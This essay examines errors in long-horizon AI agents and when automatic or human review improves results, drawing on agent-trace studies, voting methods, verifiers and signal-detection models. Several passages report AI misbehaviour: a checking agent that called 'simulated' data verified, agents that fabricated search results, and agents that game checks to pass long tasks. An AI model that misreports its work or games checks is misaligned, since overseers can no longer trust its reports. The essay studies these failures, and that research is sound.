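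Successful runs often contain errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 71% of the 610 successful runs by command-line coding agents included at least one error from which the agent recovered. Agents also repair errors in runs that go on to fail. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) counts 381 errors in 50 failed runs, and the agents later repaired 205 of the errors.

Errors in real tasks also come in bursts. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used runs in which people had marked each step as correct or incorrect. The table gives the share of steps that were wrong, depending on the step before:

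| Type of task | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use (command line) | 5.3% | 58.1% |

If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was an error, bursts of errors would last 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. Unlike the experiment with inserted errors, these figures don't show that one error causes the next. Errors could also cluster because some tasks are harder, and an agent is more likely to err throughout a hard task. Even so, treating the steps as independent would be badly wrong here.

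Whether agents recovered depended a lot on feedback. After their first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, although in 76% of cases their own reasoning had missed the mistake. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the failing tests and error messages that agents get in software work. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, perhaps because they had no comparable way to confirm a fix. Because the samples were small, the researchers treat these recovery rates as a sign of which agents recover more often, not as precise estimates. The rates also can't be compared with the 52% that Duan and colleagues found, because Rahman and colleagues counted a recovery only if the agent went on to solve the whole task.

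### Early faults, late symptoms

The errors that agents fail to fix tend to enter early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require research. For each run they recorded where the fault entered, how it spread, whether anything in the run contradicted it and whether any agent responded.

The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, or at about step 9 of a 50-step run. Most faults were wrong decisions or fabrications, such as a result for a search that no agent had carried out. The median gap between the fault and its symptom was 67% of the run, but the researchers defined the symptom as the step at which the system gave its wrong final answer or stopped, so it was bound to come late. These timings come from 88 of the 95 runs.

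In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually tried again or changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and no response completely removed the error.

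These numbers warrant caution. An LLM, Claude, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well it agreed with human annotators on the same protocol. As a partial check, they compared its results with existing human labels of the step that decided each failure, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. The sample was also not random. In one of the two main groups, many runs ended because a content filter had crashed the system, so the final answer came from the surrounding program rather than from an agent.

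All 95 runs were also failures, so the study gives no failure rate. Nor does it show that agents ignore contrary evidence 88% of the time, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed the evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. Zhao and colleagues examined both successful and failed runs, and found that signs of an error appeared in about three quarters of each. When they did, agents responded to them in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

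Their study also gives a better measure of the delay. Claude drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each failed run and decided on the final ones. Half of the 1,184 failed runs had reached each of the following points by the step shown:

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the decisive error | 7 |
| The agent can no longer recover | About 12 |
| The first visible sign of the error appears | About 16 |
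| The run ends | 27 |

"Can no longer recover" means only that this agent did not recover after that point, since nobody tested whether outside help would have worked. The median gap between the decisive error and that point was one step, shorter than it appears from the table, though in 44% of the runs it was three steps or more.

In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to change into a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder, though nothing it wrote looked wrong in itself. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

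Acting on an unchecked assumption in this way caused 31% of the decisive errors, more than any other cause. In 58% of failed runs, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Wang and colleagues also found that agents left evidence unused. This means that many failures don't come from a lack of ability.

Agents may overlook such evidence partly because the false claim is their own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models solving maths problems rarely corrected a wrong claim in their own reasoning, but did so far more often when the same text seemed to come from a user or a tool. If this also holds for long agent tasks, an agent might correct an error once someone else points it out, even if it already had the evidence.

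### When a check can still help

A check at the end of a run often comes too late to repair the damage easily. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs, a median of 48 recorded steps separated the root cause from the end. The last step also often shows no sign of trouble. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

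An early check leaves more time to fix errors, but it misses those the agent hasn't made yet. The median fault in the 95 runs entered 18% of the way through, so a check at 20% would have come too early to catch almost half of the faults. Checking only the plan would miss even more, because many faults entered while the agents were carrying it out.

A single check may achieve little whenever it happens. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate on each of 100 steps, and its errors can be fixed only within five steps, a limit invented for this example. One perfect check then covers five steps and raises the chance of success from 37% to 38%. Covering the whole task would take 20 checks. Real errors are concentrated near the start, so early checks should help more than this example suggests, and a reviewer who checks only once needs to choose the moment well.

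A reviewer has to compare the agent's assumptions with the original request and with the actual state of the files, accounts or bookings, because comparing each new step with the one before will not reveal a false assumption that both share. Restoring the agent to an earlier state and trying again is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been sufficient in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it.

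In the flight example, suppose the agent searches for the wrong date. The search and booking both succeed, and the confirmation looks normal. The best time to compare the date with the user's request is between the search and the booking, when anyone who checks can see the error and correcting it takes one more search.

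## Can better models or automatic checks remove the remaining errors?

Agents' errors don't show that a human is needed if better models would stop making them or automatic checks would catch them. For example, a program can compare the date in a flight search with the date in the user's request, so a person doesn't necessarily have to catch a wrong date. A proof that errors must remain would strengthen the case for human oversight, and one theorem seems to provide it.

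### A lower bound on error

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for base models, which have only gone through pretraining, where they learn to imitate a large body of text. The result extends the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know".

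The proof links producing true statements to recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. Then use the model as a judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Test the judge on a mixture of half valid statements, drawn as in the training text, and half randomly chosen errors. If it misjudges a share $m$ of them, the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

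$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the gap between how often the model's output and how often the training text falls among the statements that the judge accepts.

Both kinds of misjudgment correspond to errors in the model's output. If the judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than a tenth of the output. If the judge rejects a tenth of the valid text, about a tenth of a calibrated model's output must also be statements that the judge rejects. Nearly all of these must be errors, because each has a tiny probability and there are far fewer valid statements than errors. The factor of two arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

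The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For these, the minimum error rate is again roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, because that share indicates how many facts are missing from the data. If the share is 20%, each birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, and there are a billion training examples, the theorem's correction terms subtract about one percentage point, so a calibrated base model gets at least 19% wrong.

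The proof assumes error-free training data, which favours the model because real data contain errors. It also requires $\delta$ to be small. Kalai and colleagues justify this by showing that if $\delta$ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its pretraining score, so pretraining should push $\delta$ towards zero.

If a model can abstain, $\delta$ can be large enough that the bound no longer requires errors. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. If people in the training text give that answer to 5% of questions, the model gives it 95 percentage points too often, so $\delta$ is 0.95 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I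 don't know" to anything else.

Later training could teach models to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. One gave partial credit for "I don't know" and the other nine gave none, so on those nine a guess could raise a model's score but not lower it. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering.

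The theorem proves little about agents with tools. Its formula covers models that search, and errors of any kind, but the minimum error rate it gives is above zero only where the model cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. An agent that has looked up a flight number only has to copy it. Some problems, such as breaking a good cipher, are computationally too hard for any model, but a human reviewer can't solve those either.

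Abstaining is a bigger drawback for agents than for chatbots. An agent that stops because it is unsure avoids an error but leaves its task, such as booking a flight, unfinished. An agent can reach a very low error rate by deferring often, but a person then has to make the decisions it defers.

### How fast agents are improving

METR usually measures progress by time horizon. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). According to Metavert's *METR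 Benchmarking*, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

The latest figures are imprecise. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). Doublings also differ in how much progress they represent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

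A 50% success rate is also a low standard for booking flights. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes this objection to the 50% horizon of about 16 hours reported for Claude Mythos Preview, and notes that there are no data at 95% or 99%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that model's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the same trend at higher reliability.

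If an agent's failure rate were constant throughout a task, its 99% horizon would be 1/69 of its 50% horizon, or about 14 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. That gap is about six doublings, so at the recent pace, agents would do 16-hour tasks with 99% reliability a little over two years after they could do them half the time. Both the constant failure rate and the continued pace are shaky assumptions. Still, nothing in the trend suggests a fixed level of error that better models can't get below. But people will probably keep giving agents tasks at the edge of what agents can do, moving on to longer tasks once the shorter ones work.

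Progress is also uneven. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work that called for judgment. Models also designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check whether an answer is right.

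Results from ordinary work are lower than METR's but rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap with METR's results arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and staff who know it may be several times faster.

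Agents are still less likely to answer a question correctly on every run than on a single run, although the gap is small for the best models on some tasks. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents three times on each of 226 questions about land change in satellite images. For the six leading models, the share of questions answered correctly all three times (pass^3) was 2.4 points below single-run success on questions answerable by calculating from recorded variables, and 6.8 points below it on mapping questions. Weaker models were much less consistent. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right in 62% of single runs, but right all three times on only 41% of the questions.

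### A million steps without an error

If a model usually gets a step right, a program can ask it several times and keep the most common answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes $2^{20}-1$ = 1,048,575 moves. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would make about a thousand mistakes.

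Their system handles each move separately:

1. A program sends the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards the reply if it is too long or in the wrong format.
4. It repeats the request until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position becomes the input for the next move.

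Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

$$P(\text{step}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

and the whole task succeeds with probability $P(\text{step})^s$, where $s$ is the number of steps. For the 20-disc puzzle, this gives:

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
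|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a wrong step by $(1-p)/p$, about 0.001 for the more accurate model. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of three votes and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

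The steps have to be small because votes count only if they match. If a model that gets 99% of moves right made 100 moves in each reply, most of its replies would contain a mistake, and the wrong replies would differ from each other. The computation needed to get enough matching votes grows exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

Voting also works only if the votes are wrong on different steps. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two runs of the model had no errors in common. In the full puzzle, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. About 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding long or badly formatted replies helped mostly by reducing the number of moves on which several votes were wrong at once.

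Voting reduces accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong votes agree, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer only 23% of the time. This problem limited voting in Pushkin and Abbé's checkers puzzle, where most attempts at a hard move contained the same error.

Many of current models' remaining errors are of this repeated kind. In *EarthRecord*, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 of the 226 questions correctly in all three passes, 10 in two, 3 in one and 20 in none. Its accuracy averaged 88.8% in a single pass, and a majority vote would have raised this only to 89.8%. For the much weaker GPT-6 Luna, a majority vote would have done slightly worse than a single pass.

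Mixing models from different companies might make the errors less alike, but perhaps not by much. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgments with people's in psychology experiments, finds that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to do badly on the same experiments. This may not hold for agent tasks.

Nobody had to review the moves in the million-step run, but people had already done much of the thinking. They divided the task into steps and put the strategy in the prompt, although models themselves suggested that strategy most often. Meyerson and colleagues did this deliberately, to test execution on its own. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle, and that some important problems may not divide into such small steps. The result is strong evidence that a person is not needed to catch slips in carrying out a good plan, at least where the steps are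 this uniform, but it provides no evidence about whether a plan is good.

### Programs that check plans

An external verifier compares the plan with something outside the model, whereas a vote measures only whether the model's answers agree with each other. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposes combining a language model with external verifiers. The model suggests a plan, and a set of critics tests it. Some critics are conventional programs that use a formal description of what must be true before each action and what the action changes. If step 2 uses a flight number that no earlier step has produced, the critic reports the error, and the model tries again until the plan passes or the attempts run out.

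The claim about models in the title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper has held up poorly, but their design has a useful property that doesn't depend on how good the model is. If the verifier never accepts a plan that breaks its rules, no such plan gets through. A weak model just needs more attempts, or never finishes. They wanted people to help write the formal description and specify the problem, not to check every attempt.

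The guarantee holds only if those two inputs are correct. A verifier with the wrong opening hours for an airport will approve impossible plans and reject good ones. Even carefully prepared references contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test for AI models, found 16 official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

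Agents may also satisfy a check without doing the work. Metavert relays a finding that reviewers judged illegitimate at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on METR tasks longer than eight hours. A stronger model may be better at finding loopholes in the check, so improving the agent without improving the check could increase this kind of error.

### AI reviewers

Where nobody can write formal rules for checking an agent's work, a second language model can review it. A confident account of how carefully the agent worked might fool the reviewing model, however. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using five models as reviewers and 19 restaurant recommendations, each in a correct and a faulty version. A user might ask for a French restaurant in Nashville that is cheap and has good food and service. The faulty version recommended a restaurant that failed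 exactly one of the user's conditions, and the reviewing model always had a customer review that revealed the problem.

The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and changed only the trace, the agent's account of what it had done. The trace ranged from nothing to a long list of checks, including a claim that the agent had re-examined the condition the faulty restaurant failed to meet. They measured how well reviewers could tell good work from bad separately from how much doubt reviewers needed before rejecting something. A plain accuracy score combines the two.

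The traces fooled hardly anyone. Across 4,551 judgments, reviewers caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations whatever the trace said, and 98% of the time they named the right fault. What changed was the threshold. As the traces became more detailed, reviewers rejected more of the correct recommendations, up from 39% to 60% on average. The three models with downloadable weights accounted for most of the increase:

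| Reviewer | Correct work rejected, no trace | Correct work rejected, longest trace | Longest trace, with evidence labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The last column shows the effect of labeling each customer review with the restaurant's name. Without labels, reviewers often reported they couldn't tell which restaurant the evidence concerned. With labels, that complaint disappeared, but longer traces still led these three models to reject more correct work, often because no customer review confirmed some condition. The two Claude models hardly changed. Without labels, one went from 22% to 30% and the other from 26% to 37%, but neither trend was statistically clear.

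False alarms on this scale would defeat the purpose of automatic review. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right. A reviewer that catches every error but rejects 60% of the correct work would send back 640 results, of which only 100, or 16%, would contain errors. A person or another system would then have to separate the real errors from the false alarms. The reviewer's confidence may not help with this, since Qwen's confidence was about 94% when it wrongly rejected correct work and about 95% when it rightly accepted it.

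Choosing a better reviewer removes much of this problem. The results also come from one narrow kind of task. The near-perfect detection rate should be treated more cautiously than the false alarm rate, because the evidence of each fault was always visible. Chen and colleagues didn't test errors that leave no visible evidence, and many agent failures leave none until late in the run.

### What a check needs to be told

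Each of these methods compares the result with a rule, a reference answer, a majority or a written request, so none can detect a departure from a wish that nobody has expressed. In the flight example, a verifier could confirm that both flights exist, that the first leaves tomorrow morning and that the second returns tomorrow night. If the user had meant to travel for next Wednesday's meeting, the tickets would be useless, but every check would still pass. Voting would not help, because the agent could interpret "tomorrow" in the same reasonable way in a hundred runs.

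A better model might notice the mention of the meeting and suspect a mistake, and access to the user's calendar might settle it. The choice of economy class is harder to settle. If the user has never stated a cabin preference and no record of past trips exists, the agent and its checker have nothing to look up and can only find out by asking.

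## How good must a human reviewer be to improve the result?

A user who reads an agent's plan knows things the agent doesn't, such as which cabin they prefer. But the user can overlook a mistake or "correct" something that was right. Whether review raises the success rate depends on how often each of these happens and how often the agent is wrong.

### The break-even error rate

Let $e$ be the agent's error rate. The repair rate $r$ is the share of wrong plans or results that the reviewer notices and puts right. The damage rate $h$ is the share of correct ones that the reviewer makes wrong. Review adds the repaired plans to the successes and takes away the damaged ones, so the success rate changes by

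$$e\,r - (1-e)\,h$$

which is positive only if

$$e > \frac{h}{r+h}$$

Suppose a reviewer repairs 40% of wrong plans and damages 5% of correct ones. Review then raises the success rate only if the agent gets more than 0.05/0.45, or about 11%, of its plans wrong. If the agent gets 300 of 1,000 plans wrong, the reviewer repairs 120 and damages 35, which raises the success rate by 8.5 percentage points. If it gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewer has fewer wrong plans to repair and more correct ones to damage. On average, the reviewer repairs 20 and damages 47.5, which lowers the success rate by 2.75 points.

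The table gives the error rate that an agent must exceed for review to help:

| | Repairs 20% of errors | Repairs 40% | Repairs 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages 1% of correct plans | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Damages 5% | 20% | 11% | 5.9% |
| Damages 10% | 33% | 20% | 11% |

Review helps if $r/h$, the ratio of the reviewer's repair rate to their damage rate, is larger than the number of correct plans for each wrong one. That number is 19 when the agent errs 5% of the time and 99 when it errs 1% of the time. With the 1% agent, a reviewer who repairs 40% of errors must damage fewer than about 1 in 250 correct plans. A reviewer who helps today may therefore do harm after a model upgrade that reduces the agent's errors, even if the reviewer's own rates stay the same.

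The formula counts all errors equally and assumes that review costs nothing. A related rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes the costs of an error and of a review.

### Seven clinical studies

The formula compares reviewed work with the agent's unreviewed work. Complementary performance also requires beating the person working alone, but if the agent is more accurate than the person, any reviewed work that beats the agent's also beats the person's. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove an equivalent result for people who judge a case, see an AI's answer and then decide. If the AI is more accurate and the person never changes an answer they both agree on, the team beats both members exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

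They applied their framework to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and gave a final diagnosis. Their counts are detailed enough to calculate the repair and damage rates:

| Study | AI's error rate | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even error rate | Team's accuracy minus AI's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 11% | +10.4 |
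| Colorectal endoscopy | 27% | 42% | 5% | 12% | +7.3 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 14% | +4.3 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% | −3.0 |
| Heart rhythms (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 38% | −3.6 |
| Bleeding risk | 17% | 49% | 16% | 25% | −5.6 |

In the first three studies, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and the two working together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the team did worse than the AI alone. Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, so these error rates are weak evidence of how often real diagnostic software errs.

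The clinicians did better with the AI than without it in all seven studies. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than the people using it, because they need only follow its advice.

In all four studies, clinicians mostly kept a wrong first diagnosis when the AI was right. This suggests almost the opposite of the "dominance trap" to which Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures, in which a strong AI leads people to stop correcting it. In the knee MRI study, clinicians whose first diagnosis was wrong when the AI was right kept it in 238 of 284 cases. They also readily corrected the AI, keeping a right first diagnosis in 202 of the 223 cases where the AI was wrong.

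### Why average accuracy is not enough

The radiologists in the MRI study were right 76% of the time on their own, and the endoscopists in the colorectal study 77%. Yet the radiologists corrected more of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, and also changed almost four times as large a share of its correct answers to wrong ones. We could not have predicted this difference from their solo accuracy.

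The repair rate depends only on the cases that the agent got wrong, so a reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't determine it. Suppose an agent and a person each get 10 of 100 flight requests wrong. If they fail on the same ten, the person doesn't have the right answer to any of the agent's errors. If they fail on different requests, the person could correct all ten. Estimating $r$ therefore requires showing reviewers the agent's actual mistakes, and estimating $h$ requires showing them plans that the agent got right.

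Repairing an error also takes two steps, noticing it and fixing it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured these steps separately, using language models as reviewers instead of people. One model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. The solver itself and other models then reviewed the same solutions. When a reviewer rejected a solution, the solver read the criticism and revised its work once.

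| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 85% | 35% | 9 of 48 | 3 of 52 |
| A mid-sized model from another company | 56% | 2% | 12 of 48 | 0 of 52 |
| A weak model | 4% | 0% | 0 of 48 | 0 of 52 |

The solver detected the most errors when reviewing its own work, but it repaired fewer than the mid-sized model did. Its damage rate was also low, but only because it failed to act on its own criticism in 15 of the 18 cases where it wrongly rejected a correct solution. It spoiled the solution in the other 3. If it had spoiled all 18, it would have had 43 correct answers instead of 58.

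Self-review repaired 19% of errors and damaged 6% of correct solutions, so it breaks even when the solver is wrong about 24% of the time. Here the solver was wrong almost half the time, and self-review gained 6 points, though the gain was not statistically significant. At an error rate of 10%, the same repair and damage rates would have lost about 3 points. This was a small pilot, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions, so the ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere.

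### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer can repair more errors by becoming better at recognising them or simply by flagging more plans. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, distinguishes the two by separating sensitivity from threshold. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong plans from correct ones. The threshold is how much evidence of an error the reviewer needs before flagging a plan.

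Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones, although someone must first choose a standard of fairness. They also argue that features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity and the tendency to report errors. A reviewer who misses many errors may therefore need better evidence, or may only need to be more willing to object.

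*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the simplest version of the theory, which works like this for a reviewer:

1. Each plan gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, expressed as a number $x$.
2. Among correct plans, $x$ follows a bell curve centred on 0. Among wrong plans it follows an equally wide bell curve centred on $d'$. Both have a standard deviation of 1.
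3. The reviewer flags a plan if $x$ is above a threshold $k$.

The distance $d'$ is the reviewer's sensitivity. If it is 0, the reviewer cannot tell wrong plans from correct ones. Researchers can estimate it as $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the share of wrong plans the reviewer flags, $F$ is the share of correct plans the reviewer flags, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

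The best threshold depends on how common errors are. Assume for simplicity that flagging a wrong plan always puts it right, that flagging a correct plan always spoils it, and that both mistakes, missing an error and spoiling a correct plan, cost the same. The reviewer should then flag a plan whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. That happens above

$$k = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

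For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5, this gives:

| Share of plans that are wrong | Wrong plans flagged | Correct plans flagged | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% | +27.3 |
| 30% | 57% | 9% | +10.6 |
| 10% | 24% | 1.3% | +1.2 |
| 5% | 11% | 0.3% | +0.2 |

When 5% of plans are wrong, this ideal reviewer flags only about 9 plans in 1,000, of which 6 are wrong and 3 are correct. The other 44 errors get through. If a reviewer with the same sensitivity flagged more plans, the additional flags would spoil more plans than they rescued. A manager who saw so few flags might wrongly conclude that the reviewer was approving everything without reading it.

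The ideal reviewer also has little influence on the outcome when errors are rare. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a model based on information theory, applied to autonomous weapons. It finds that the human's share of causal responsibility is often low, even when the human is given major functions.

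However, an ideal reviewer never lowers expected success, because they can always flag nothing and leave the success rate unchanged. If their sensitivity is above zero, some threshold slightly improves the success rate, because a plan that looks suspicious enough is more likely to be wrong than right. Under these assumptions, review lowers the success rate only if the threshold is badly set.

The reviewer in the first example, who repairs 40% of errors and damages 5% of correct plans, has a sensitivity of about 1.4. Their threshold for flagging a plan would be ideal if 21% of the agent's plans were wrong. With an agent that errs 5% of the time, that threshold lowers the success rate by 2.75 percentage points. The same reviewer could raise the success rate by about 0.2 points by flagging only 8% of errors and 0.2% of correct plans. But if missing an error does much more harm than spoiling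 a correct plan, a low threshold may be sensible even though it lowers the success rate.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* contains a similar result for people who receive advice from an AI. In this model, advice never makes a person do worse if they weigh it perfectly, allowing for how much of it they already knew. Any failure to achieve complementary performance therefore comes from using the advice badly. Better AI always helps a person who weighs its advice perfectly, but less so if they and the AI rely on the same information or if they are already an expert.

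### Why reviewers set bad thresholds

To find the best threshold, reviewers need to know roughly how often the agent is wrong, and they may not notice when this changes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, the AI became less reliable during the experiment. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing this, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes. But their average trust in the AI fell somewhat, so some may have adjusted without knowing why.

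Reviewers also need a realistic idea of their own ability. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. An overconfident reviewer would treat weak suspicions as strong evidence and flag too much. Overconfidence could also explain why the clinicians held on to wrong diagnoses.

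The way an AI presents its help can also change the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some got no help, some got an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation.

Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before saying a theme was present. The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. Participants were looking for themes, not AI errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether recommendations make reviewers flag more or fewer errors.

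### What calibration cannot guarantee

The ideal reviewer knows how often the agent is wrong and what its wrong plans tend to look like. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) studies what is possible without this knowledge.

In this setting, two or more judges, human or AI, each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. All of them are calibrated, so when a judge says 80%, the answer is yes 80% of the time. A fixed rule then combines their probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident judge.

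Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate judge in every possible situation. This is a much lower standard than complementary performance, which requires beating the most accurate judge. They prove that a rule is reliable only if it always follows the same judge, except where another judge is completely certain.

An example shows how a sensible rule can fail. A person and an AI judge whether 100 plans are right, and the rule follows whichever is more confident. The plans are of three types:

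| Plans | Truth | Person's probability that the plan is right | AI's probability that the plan is right | The rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Wrong | 78% | 33% | Right |
| 70 | Right | 78% | 100% | Right |
| 10 | Right | 100% | 33% | Right |

Both judges are calibrated. The person gives each of the 90 plans a 78% chance of being right, and 70 are right. The AI gives 30 of those plans a 33% chance each, and 10 of the 30 are right. Working alone, the person accepts every plan and makes 20 mistakes, while the AI rejects the 30 plans and makes 10. Following the rule also results in 20 mistakes, because on the 20 wrong plans the person is more confident that they are right (78%) than the AI is that they are wrong (67%).

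If the person and the AI swap roles on another 100 plans, the person makes 10 mistakes, the AI makes 20, and the rule leads to another 20. Over all 200 plans, the team makes 40 mistakes by following the rule, more than the 30 that either member makes alone.

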